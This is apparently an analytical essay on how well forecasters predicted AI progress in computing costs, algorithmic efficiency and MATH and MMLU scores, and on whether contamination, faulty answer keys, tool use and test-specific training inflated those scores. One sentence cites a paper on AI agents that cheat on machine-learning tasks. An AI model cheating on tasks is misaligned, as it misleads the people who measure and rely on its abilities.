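Epoch AI estimates that a dollar bought six times as much computing in 2023 as the superforecasters expected it to buy at the end of 2024, and nearly three times as much as the top of their range. Epoch AI also found that computing per dollar improves by about 26% a year for the best chips. At that rate, the figure for the end of 2024 would be a little over 5 quintillion, seven or eight times the median forecast.

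Most of this error came from old data. The question's description linked to a Wikipedia article on chip prices that left out the newest AI processors. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and noted that most forecasters had therefore predicted future prices higher than those already available. The superforecasters had also missed Minerva's score on MATH at first, but many forecasters never corrected their mistake about prices.

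The superforecasters' view of the trend was less far off. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price of computing halves every 4.1 years, while 26% annual growth in computing per dollar halves it about every three years. Their reasons for expecting slower progress included physical limits on chip design and the risk of a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Their reasons for expecting faster progress included optical and quantum computing. These arguments had little bearing on a forecast for 2024, which needed only current prices and a short extrapolation.

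Cotra's 2020 forecast was even lower than the superforecasters', but in 2022 she raised it almost tenfold after correcting three assumptions. She had based the first version on a chip that was about to be replaced by one two to three times as powerful for the money. She had used the rental price that ordinary customers pay, although large companies get discounts of a half to two-thirds. She had also assumed that developers use a third of a chip's capacity, but they now manage about half. Together, these corrections amount to a factor of between 6 and 13.5. The tournament's question specified the retail price at release, so Hadshar attributes most of the gap between Cotra and the superforecasters to the discounts.

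### Training efficiency on ImageNet

The third question was about how much more efficient algorithms would become. In 2012, a program called AlexNet drew attention to the methods behind today's AI by its success at recognising images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As researchers improve those methods, new programs need less computation to match AlexNet's accuracy. Participants predicted how many times less they would need by the end of 2024 and of 2030.

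The forecasters' main source was a study by two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained a series of image-recognition programs and found that the best one in 2019 matched AlexNet with 44 times less computation. The amount required had halved about every 16 months. One team extended this pace to get a factor of 382 for 2024 and 9,768 for 2030. Most forecasters expected progress to slow. Some argued that a 44-fold gain is hard to repeat, and others that researchers now cared more about building very large models than about efficiency.

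The superforecasters' medians for the two dates imply that the computation required would halve every 19 months. Expressed as yearly growth rates, both groups' ranges were below what Epoch AI's researchers estimated for image recognition in December 2022.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Experts | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 2.5 times |

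Epoch AI's estimate is equivalent to halving the computation every nine months. It suggests that forecasters underestimated progress here too, but it isn't conclusive, because it covers image recognition in general rather than the computation needed to match a program from 2012. Developers have little reason to compete at matching an old program with less computation, and one team noticed that nobody had submitted a result to the public table OpenAI had set up for this.

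The possible answers for 2024 therefore vary widely. If nobody had improved on the 2019 result, the factor would still be 44. If the computation required had kept halving every 16 months, it would be about 800, and if it had halved every nine months, about 7,700. This question provides the weakest evidence of the three about the forecasters, because someone who understood the pace of research well could still have scored badly, depending on whether anyone ran the experiment.

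### What the forecasts imply about transformative AI

These three quantities matter for longer-term forecasts because some models of AI progress use them as inputs. In 2020 Cotra published a model of when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the economy on a vast scale. It starts with a wide range of estimates of how much computation this would take with 2020 methods. Cotra derived these from biology, for example from the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or all animals performed over the course of evolution. The model then calculates when that much computation becomes affordable, given how much a developer will spend, how many operations a dollar buys and how quickly better algorithms reduce the requirement.

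Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, which would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations at her 2022 figure for the price of computing. The superforecasters expected a cost of $35 million, which would buy about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at the price they forecast, less than a hundredth as many. Cotra also expected spending to grow faster after that, doubling every 2.5 years at first, compared with every 8.4 years according to the superforecasters' median forecasts.

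Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost is about half of what Cotra forecast for 2025 and 14 times what the superforecasters forecast for 2024. Cotra's forecast was too high but much closer than theirs, although she made it two years before the tournament. By 2022 she had become less confident in it, partly because of the same fall in technology shares that had influenced the superforecasters.

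Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the probability that enough computation for transformative AI is affordable by each date. The high row uses the ends of the superforecasters' ranges that most favour rapid progress, and the low row uses the opposite ends.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
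| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters', high | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters', median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters', low | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The superforecasters' medians delay the model's median date by about 40 years. Their forecast of slow growth in spending causes the largest part of the delay, followed by their forecast of a slower fall in the price of computing. Both forecasts have so far been too pessimistic. Their efficiency forecast brings the date forward, because Cotra assumed that the computation required would halve only every 2 to 3.5 years. She deliberately chose a slower pace than the ImageNet results suggested, because researchers can improve on a narrow test more easily than on general abilities. When Hadshar applied a similar correction to the superforecasters' figure, the model's results barely changed.

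A second comparison used the Direct Approach, a model that Epoch AI published in 2023. It uses the way language models improve as they grow, instead of biology, to estimate the computation required. The median date for transformative AI is 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The later dates are again mainly due to slower growth in spending. The error about the cost in 2024 makes very little difference by itself. If spending triples every year, starting from half the true figure delays reaching any given level of spending by less than eight months. At the superforecasters' rates of growth, the same shortfall takes between 7 and 11 years to make up.

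In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the probability is about 35% in Cotra's model and 53% in Epoch AI's. Most of them evidently didn't accept that affordable computation would be enough for transformative AI, so correcting their cost forecasts might not have changed their view much.

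Their survey answers were also inconsistent. They gave a 3.75% chance of such growth by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, with 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100.

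## Forecasters who came closer, and how they reasoned

In July 2022, after the first results of his contest and before the tournament closed, Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts of the record MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. Both actual scores fell near the middle of his ranges. His published reasoning used only public information, so it helps show how much of the progress people could have foreseen in 2022.

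### Forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt and his research group produced his forecasts in a one-hour exercise. They listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down forecasts, discussed them and revised them. Metaculus users and the Hypermind forecasters who had done badly in the contest's first year forecast the same records at about the same time. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives the medians.

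| Forecaster, July 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | About 82% |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* calls him and the Metaculus crowd "well-calibrated", but two results can't show that, because someone whose ranges were far too wide would also see results land near the middle. His 80% range for MATH ran from 55% to 90%, so a result inside it shows little skill. His medians are more impressive, since both were within 5 points of the results.

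Metaculus users could keep changing their forecasts, so their last ones are weaker evidence of foresight. The crowd's final median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, but GPT-4's score had been public for months by the deadline. On MATH, the last median that Metaculus shows is 76.3%, which is further from the result than the crowd's forecast in July 2022.

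Steinhardt thought Hypermind's MATH forecast was better than his own because its range was narrower and still contained the result. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year in a row. They could submit forecasts until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt had publicly said 72.5% was too low. By October, Google's Flan-PaLM had already scored 75.2%.

### Steinhardt's method

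For MATH, Steinhardt listed ways in which someone might improve on Minerva and estimated how many points each would add.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among solutions | 8, possibly up to 25 |
| Further training on more mathematical text | About 5 |
| A base model trained on more text for its size | 4 |
| Better prompts for step-by-step solutions | 3 to 5, possibly 10 |
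| A larger model | About 2 |
| Better collection and processing of web pages | Small |

He derived some of these numbers from published results. For example, Chinchilla performed about as well as a PaLM-like model four times its size. Making Minerva nearly nine times larger had added 7 points, so he guessed that an improvement equivalent to a fourfold increase in size would add about 4.

The typical estimates add up to about 23 points. Steinhardt did not expect every improvement to happen, so he settled on a median gain of 21 points, to 71%, if a large organisation tried to raise the score.

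He then checked this estimate against the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would have taken it to 85%. Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, he assumed the record would rise at 60% of its earlier pace, which again gave 71%.

He also estimated the chance of a year with neither a new leading language model nor major work on mathematics. Developers had released six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such releases come at random, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He put the chance of a year without major work on mathematics at 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6%. He raised this to about 12%, partly because quiet years in the two areas probably coincide and partly because developers might not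 test a new model on MATH.

His combined median was 71%. He raised it to 73% to be closer to the Metaculus crowd, which took it slightly further from the result.

For MMLU, he began by combining the scores of two existing models. Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Using Minerva for those 19 of the 57 subjects would add 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points to Chinchilla's overall 67.5%, bringing it to 74.2%. He then assumed that scores would rise at three-quarters of their earlier pace of 1.2 points a month, which gave 85%. A second estimate, based on a list of specific improvements, gave only 79.2%. After weighing the two estimates and allowing for a year without a new model, he chose 82%.

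A cruder calculation, extending the trend of 1.2 points a month from Chinchilla's score in March 2022, would have done better. It gives 85.5% for June 2023, less than a point below the result. But the same trend passes 100% before the end of 2024, so anyone forecasting for the tournament's deadline had to judge when progress would slow.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to get around this ceiling by using models' scores on many benchmarks to place them on a single scale of capability. It found that extrapolating the trend on that scale in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress.

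### Where the gains came from

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) set the 2023 MATH record in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained GPT-4 further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material. Next, they had it solve practice problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it on those so that it would lay out its steps clearly.

Steinhardt later guessed how much each change had contributed to the rise from 50.3% to 69.6%.

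| Change from Minerva | Estimated contribution in points |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| Larger model | +5 |
| Better balance between model size and training text | +4 |
| More training text overall | +2 |
| Less specifically mathematical text | −1 |

He had listed most of these sources in advance, but he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more text, and that a new model could be worse than Minerva in some respect. He had expected gains in step-by-step reasoning, but mainly from better prompts rather than extra training.

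The match between his list and the real causes is weaker evidence of insight than his forecast. He made the breakdown after he knew the total, and OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. The largest item is based on an analogy with another mathematics benchmark, where similar training raised a model's score from 74% to 82%. Lightman and colleagues did this training only to get solutions in the right format and did not measure what it added.

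He had expected a better way of choosing among solutions to matter most. Lightman and colleagues trained a second model on about 800,000 human judgments to rate each step of a solution, then picked the solution it rated highest. This raised the score to 78.2% on 500 test problems. The result did not count, however, because the second model had also trained on the other 4,500 problems in the MATH test set, and the contest's rules excluded any use of that set.

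Steinhardt settled ambiguous cases while also forecasting, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy". The decision did not obviously help him, since a result of 78.2% would have fallen at about the 64th percentile of his forecast instead of the 41st, making the forecast roughly as good.

He predicted that general improvements to language models would matter more for MMLU than work aimed at the test, and they did. GPT-4 set the record without step-by-step prompts or a system for looking up facts. He slightly underestimated how much a bigger, better-trained model would achieve by itself.

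### Checking his ranking of the forecasters

In August 2023 Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind's forecasters. The tournament's questions had not yet resolved, so he judged its groups against the Metaculus crowd's newer forecasts instead of actual outcomes.

He ranked the two tournament groups correctly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's final figures, the AI experts assigned the eventual results on both benchmarks more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters did.

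His own lead over the AI experts is less certain, because he judged himself on one-year forecasts and them on two-year forecasts. His median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as theirs, and about 14 points below the 94.8% that Barnett's question resolved at. But if his forecast had the same deadline as theirs, he gave a score that high roughly a 10% chance, about twice what the experts' percentiles imply.

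The Metaculus crowd has a stronger claim to first place. In July 2022 it also forecast the two later years.

| Deadline | Metaculus median for MATH | Metaculus median for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 83% | 88% |
| June 2025 | 88% | 93% |

At the end of 2024, halfway between these dates, the crowd's medians would be about 85.5% on MATH and 90.5% on MMLU. The MATH figure was still 9 points too low. On MMLU, the best models passed 90%, which the Metaculus crowd had considered about as likely as not. The tournament's superforecasters, predicting three months later and with more information, gave it a chance of about 5%, which is the clearest sign that their MMLU error was avoidable.

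Hypermind's last place depends on a single bad forecast, since its forecasters did well on MATH.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats Steinhardt's reviews as evidence that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. The numbers are consistent with that, but "machine-learning researchers" here means one professor's group and a handful of tournament participants. Steinhardt also suspected that experts who register forecasts are more accurate than those who don't. The paper's recommendation is sounder than its interpretation of these results. It calls for frequent contests on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for each type of forecaster.

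### An earlier tournament with errors in both directions

Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the crowd's forecasts on those questions for bias. For each question, he calculated the percentile of the crowd's forecast where the result fell. If the crowd were unbiased, those percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

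Over all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias. When he separated them by subject, the errors went in different directions.

| Subject | Error in the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too little progress |
| Computing hardware | Too much |
| Number of research papers | Too much |
| Economic measures, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly too much, possibly by chance |

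The hardware questions were about the performance of graphics chips per dollar and the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. They did not cover the cost of training an AI model, which the tournament's forecasters underestimated. Prieto doubted that some of the measures had much to do with AI, since most of those supercomputers run scientific simulations and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

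Forecasters have not always been too cautious about AI. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected faster progress than occurred in games and robotics, and slower progress than occurred in language and programming. The 2021 contest's forecasters were also too optimistic about robustness. The repeated underestimates are mostly of how well language models do on tests, and language models are the systems that matter most to the tournament's AI questions.

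Prieto's results also make the Metaculus crowd's success with MATH and MMLU look less dependable. In the earlier tournament, about 70% of the crowd's forecasts beat an even spread of probability over the possible answers, and its average score was well below its usual standard on numerical questions. Metaculus had already analyzed all the AI questions on its site and reported that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Simple baselines are easy to beat, so this does not show that the crowd will keep beating specialists.

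### Possible causes of the low forecasts

Out-of-date information explains the superforecasters' first MATH forecasts, which ignored Minerva. Even before Minerva appeared, the published record of 6.9%, set by the old model GPT-2, understated what existing AI could do by a factor of nearly three. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that an OpenAI model that was already public solved 19.1% of the problems. Nobody had previously published a comparable test of that model on the whole benchmark.

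This cannot explain the final forecasts, because participants had months to learn about Minerva before October. GPT-4 was still secret, but Steinhardt's reasoning did not depend on it. GPT-4's developers were better placed than any outsider to predict its scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that a model's benchmark scores could be predicted from its training compute if the researchers had results from models trained with at least about a hundredth as much compute.

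Forecasters may also have stayed too close to current values on some questions, though two of their forecasts don't fit a general habit of doing so. Hypermind displayed the current record beside each question, and its MMLU median was only 5 points above that record and below what two existing models could already achieve together. On MATH, however, the same forecasters expected a rise of 14 points in a year. The tournament's participants also expected carbon capture to grow far beyond its current level, and it didn't.

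Ranges that were too narrow made the misses worse. On MATH, the AI experts' 95th percentile for 2024 was 15 points above their median, while Steinhardt's 90th percentile was 17 points above his median for a date only a year away. Prieto found the same problem when the Metaculus crowd expected too much. In those cases, the result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. But narrow ranges produce surprises on both sides, and the tournament's surprises on AI were all on the high side, so the medians must have been too low as well.

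The evidence for deference is mostly anecdotal. One commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post thought groupthink had led experts to lower their cost forecasts after talking to superforecasters, and had noticed superforecasters deferring to one another elsewhere. This may have happened on the cost question, but Hypermind's participants competed for money, barely discussed the questions and still made the worst MMLU forecast. Steinhardt also deferred when he moved his MATH median towards the Metaculus crowd's, but this did little harm because that crowd was well informed.

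The superforecasters' MMLU forecast fits the mistake of expecting a trend to break too soon better than it fits any of these. To stay below 90% until the end of 2024, the score could rise from Chinchilla's 67.5% by at most 0.68 points a month, or 57% of the earlier pace. The superforecasters were about 95% confident that it would rise no faster than that. Some slowing was certain, because no score can exceed 100%, but nothing in the record up to 2022 justified so much confidence that it would come that early. Forecasters later made a similar mistake on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was 20 points too low, and that some respondents had argued from how hard the test seemed without extrapolating its scores.

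## Whether the test scores overstate what models can do

The forecasters could have judged AI's abilities correctly and still mispredicted its test scores. MATH and its solutions had been public since 2021, so models could have memorised them in training. Developers could also train a model on similar problems, let it choose among many attempts or give it a calculator. A forecaster who expected the best system of 2024 to solve 80% of new competition problems may therefore have estimated its ability well. The record of 94.8% on MATH may only show that the test had become easy to beat.

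Even if the test scores overstate what models can do, the forecasts were still inaccurate. The tournament asked about scores, so anyone who expected inflated scores should have forecast higher ones. Whether the errors are also evidence that the forecasters misjudged AI progress depends on how many points each flaw in the tests added to the scores.

### How researchers detect contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, which raises its score without making it better at new problems.

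Developers can search their own training data for test questions. The simplest search looks for long runs of identical words, but it misses reworded questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper about AI agents that cheat on machine-learning tasks, notes that test material can also leak through other datasets built from a benchmark. Some developers therefore combine several methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, including the widely used 500-problem version of MATH, for identical passages, near-duplicates and questions with the same meaning.

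Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to test the model instead. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the beginning of each problem and let them continue. One prompt was only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different problem.

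The table shows how two models responded when given the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench is a newer test, and the version used here is from May 2025.

| Model | MATH problems completed word for word | MATH problems answered correctly | LiveMathBench problems completed word for word | LiveMathBench problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
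| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The Qwen model could not have guessed the exact ending of half the problems, so it had clearly memorised much of the test. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for correct answers. In a second experiment, the researchers gave out the rewards at random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH still went up, while Llama's did not. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards gave the Qwen model no reliable gain. The researchers concluded that the training had helped it recall answers, although much of its gain on MATH came from getting used to the prompt format.

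These experiments are good evidence of contamination, but they don't measure how many points it added, because a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorized. To measure the inflation, researchers have to compare scores on the old questions with scores on new ones.

### Scores on new and altered questions

Much of the early work was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that are easier than those in MATH. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style. To check that the new problems were no harder, they gave other people 15 minutes to solve as many as they could. These people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.

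The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Several families of smaller models did consistently worse on them, but the leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Their developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because the French company Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed test questions for that model alone.

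A later study of altered GSM8K questions, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), found a similar pattern. The small models Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B scored 6% and 4% lower on the altered questions than on the originals, while GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored only about 1% lower. Two other small models scored 2% higher on the altered questions, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

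*DCR* (2025) gives a much larger estimate, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 59.5% to 38.0%. Instead of testing the model on new questions, *DCR* estimated its contamination at 36.1% and reduced its score by that proportion (59.5 × 0.639 = 38.0). This assumes the model could not have solved any of the problems removed from its score without having seen them. The studies with new questions suggest that models can solve many such problems.

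The most useful evidence for MATH comes from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Between them, twelve PhD students rewrote 279 of the benchmark's hardest problems, each in two ways. The simple version changes details such as the numbers, which changes the answer but not the method needed. The hard version makes a small change that stops the original method from working.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which happens a third of the time when the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, got the hard version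 wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of them, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

The table shows how many points each model gained or lost on the rewritten problems. Of the 279 originals, 115 came from MATH's official test set and the rest from practice problems that developers may use for training.

| Model | Score on the originals | Simple version, all problems | Simple version, test set only | Hard version, all problems |
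|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | +0.7 | +2.6 | −15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | −1.4 | +3.5 | −14.3 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 0.0 | +0.9 | −15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | −5.0 | −0.9 | −27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | −6.1 | −7.0 | −25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | −7.2 | −4.4 | −31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | −5.0 | +1.7 | −26.5 |

The simple versions are the better check for contamination because they are about as hard as the original problems, but a memorized answer to the original would be wrong. The first three models, which reason at length before answering, scored almost as well on the simple versions as on the originals. Two of them are close relatives of o1, the OpenAI model that probably set the 2024 record. With only 115 test problems, chance could change a score by several points, but if contamination had greatly inflated the original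 scores, the drop would have been bigger.

The Qwen model lost only 4 to 7 points when the details changed, even though a sister model had memorised more than half of the 500 problems that Wu and colleagues used. Memorising a test seems to add far fewer points than one would expect from the number of memorised problems.

The drop of about 15 points on the hard versions needs a different explanation, because most of these problems are harder and a model that had never seen the originals would also lose points. Huang and colleagues also inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to a remembered method or assumption that no longer applied. If those 20 are typical, such errors account for roughly 6 of the 16 points it lost. This is a weakness in the model's reasoning, but it doesn't mean that its score on the original test was too high, since the remembered methods do solve the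 original problems.

### Wrong answers in the MMLU key

Errors in a test's answer key usually lower a good model's score. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

Some questions have a wrong answer in the key, no correct option or more than one. Others are impossible to understand. One econometrics question asks about "equation 16", which it doesn't include. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two mean the same thing. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions the experts checked.

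A model that answered every sound question correctly and never matched the answer key on a faulty one would score about 93.5%. If it matched the key on a quarter of the faulty questions, as it would by guessing, it would score about 95.1%. The practical ceiling may be a little higher, because a badly worded question can still have the right answer in the key.

A score of 90% therefore understates how well a model does on the sound questions. If the model matches the answer key on a quarter of the faulty questions, which make up 6.5% of the test, it gets 1.6 points from them. The other 88.4 points come from the sound questions, so the model answers 94.5% of those correctly.

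The effect was very large in virology, where ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the questions but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones alone. But the reported fall in GPT-4's human sexuality score, from 91% to 43% without the faulty questions, is not believable, because at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty.

The faulty questions also provide a weak test for contamination, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key unless the key was in its training data. In law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues thought the models might have memorised the answers. In law, the result could also arise without memorisation, because many questions depend on US law without saying so, and a model that answers according to US law will match the key.

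A low score on a harder exam is poor evidence that MMLU scores are inflated. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, on which o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-4o 2.7% while the best models scored above 90% on MMLU. But the exam's organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so the low scores were partly a result of how the questions were selected. Later models soon scored higher, with GPT-5 reaching 25.3%.

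### Prompts, voting and the 500-problem subset

The way a developer runs a test can change the score by as much as a better model would. Voting among many solutions added about 15 points to the medium-sized Minerva's score on MATH. Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen base models they tested did much worse when the problems were in the models' official chat format. Developers can choose the testing method and prompt that suit their own model, so their published scores are sometimes higher than those from outside tests with a standard prompt.

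None of this does much to defend the forecasts. Minerva's use of step-by-step solutions and voting was public before the tournament closed, so participants could have taken it into account. By late 2024 the best models no longer needed voting. In Huang and colleagues' tests, o1-mini got 94.3% of the hardest problems right without voting or tools, though its long reasoning uses a lot of computation.

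If voting raised the largest Minerva model's score by as much as it raised the medium-sized one's, the largest would have scored about 35% without it. The 2024 record is about 60 points higher than that, compared with 44 points higher than the official record of 50.3%. The change in conditions therefore makes progress look slower than it was.

Lightman and colleagues created the 500-problem version of MATH by picking problems at random from the 5,000 in the test set, so it shouldn't be systematically easier or harder than the full set. Chance in the selection could still move the score of a model that solves about 95% of the problems by about 2 points either way. A more serious drawback is that some developers train on the other 4,500 test problems. Their models still haven't seen the 500 problems used to test them, but they have had more practice on very similar ones.

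### Code and the score of 84.3%

In August 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, its tool for writing and running programs. That was almost 15 points above the best result that had counted in June. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of using code, because the two systems differed in other ways.

Some math problems are much easier with a program. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, 4 when divided by 11 and 5 when divided by 13. A contestant needs a method for combining the three conditions. Someone with a computer can write a few lines of code that try 1, 2, 3 and so on until they reach 213, which takes no insight. Huang and colleagues banned code from their own tests because they found that this kind of search trivially solved many of the problems.

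The commenter on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* who wanted to exclude the result said they had made the rule clear in an early 2022 comment on Barnett's Metaculus question, and that the people who took the test had no calculators. The commenter did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

Others replied that the line between a model and its tools was artificial. One argued that the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in theory contain a calculator. The first commenter answered that a human brain also computes, yet everyone understands that an exam that bans calculators still allows mental arithmetic.

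Both sides have a point, since excluding code makes sense for judging how well a model reasons, and including it makes sense for judging what a company could do with the model. For a forecast, the written rules matter most, and a restriction that appears only in a comment is easy to miss.

Allowing models to use code made a big difference in 2023. Ten months after the tournament closed, AI had passed the tournament experts' median forecast of 80% with code but was still 10 points short without it. By the end of 2024 the difference hardly mattered, because models without any tools had scored well above 84.3%.

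### Training for a known test

Developers are allowed to train on MATH's practice problems, and it is unclear whether the resulting gains count as capability. One way to judge this is to see whether a model does equally well on problems it hasn't practised.

| Model | Original practice problems | Simple versions of them | Original test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
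| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% |

MetaMath had mostly learned particular problems, since it failed when the numbers in them were changed. Llama had learned something more general but still did much better on problems it had probably been trained on than on others. o1-mini showed no meaningful difference. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern as MetaMath's among little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. These models did substantially worse on new grade-school problems, so their developers had apparently raised their scores more than their ability to solve such problems.

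If practice lets a model solve new problems, the model has gained a real ability, even if a narrow one. The Olympiad is a useful check of this because its problems are new each year, and AI systems have won gold in it. But heavy practice limits how far a mathematics score can be generalised. A company that spends a year training its models on problems with checkable answers may have made much less progress on work that is harder to grade.

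### How much of the error these flaws explain

The 2024 record on MATH was nearly 15 points above the AI experts' median forecast, and further above the superforecasters'. The table shows the record reduced by amounts that seem possible given the studies of altered problems.

| Assumption about the 94.8% record | Adjusted score | Points above the AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 94.8% | 14.8 |
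| Inflation of 1.4 points, the largest drop among the three reasoning models | 93.4% | 13.4 |
| Inflation of 7 points, as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 7.8 |
| The same, with a 500-problem subset that was 2 points too easy | 85.8% | 5.8 |

The second row is the most plausible, because it comes from the models most like the one that probably set the record. The last two rows deliberately favor the forecasters, but even they leave the result above both groups' medians. They would make it much less surprising, though, because a score of 86% or 88% is well below both groups' 95th percentiles, which were about 93% for the superforecasters and 95% for the AI experts.

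Only switching to the hard versions of the problems brings the best models down to 80%, with o1-mini scoring 78.5%. But those versions were made by taking problems from Level 5, the most difficult level of MATH, and having annotators make them harder. Someone who predicted 80% on the ordinary test would presumably have predicted a much lower score on the hard versions.

Correcting for MMLU's known flaws makes the forecasts look less accurate. A score of 90% becomes about 94.5% after correcting for faulty questions, so contamination would have to add more than 4 points before the reported score overstated what the model knew. No equally good study has tested models on rewritten MMLU questions, so inflation of that size is possible. Even then, the two errors would roughly cancel, leaving a score near 90%. The superforecasters had put the chance of exceeding that level at only about 5%.

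QuALITY has had less scrutiny, but its result was close to what the AI experts expected, and the official record was probably too low.

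## Evidence of capability from outside the benchmarks

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. These results are more reliable evidence of mathematical ability than any score on MATH, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. They do little to show whether the record MATH score of 94.8% at the end of 2024 was inflated, because newer models produced them. But they are relevant to the broader question of whether AI was really becoming as good at mathematics as the rising scores suggested.

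### Erdős's unit distance problem

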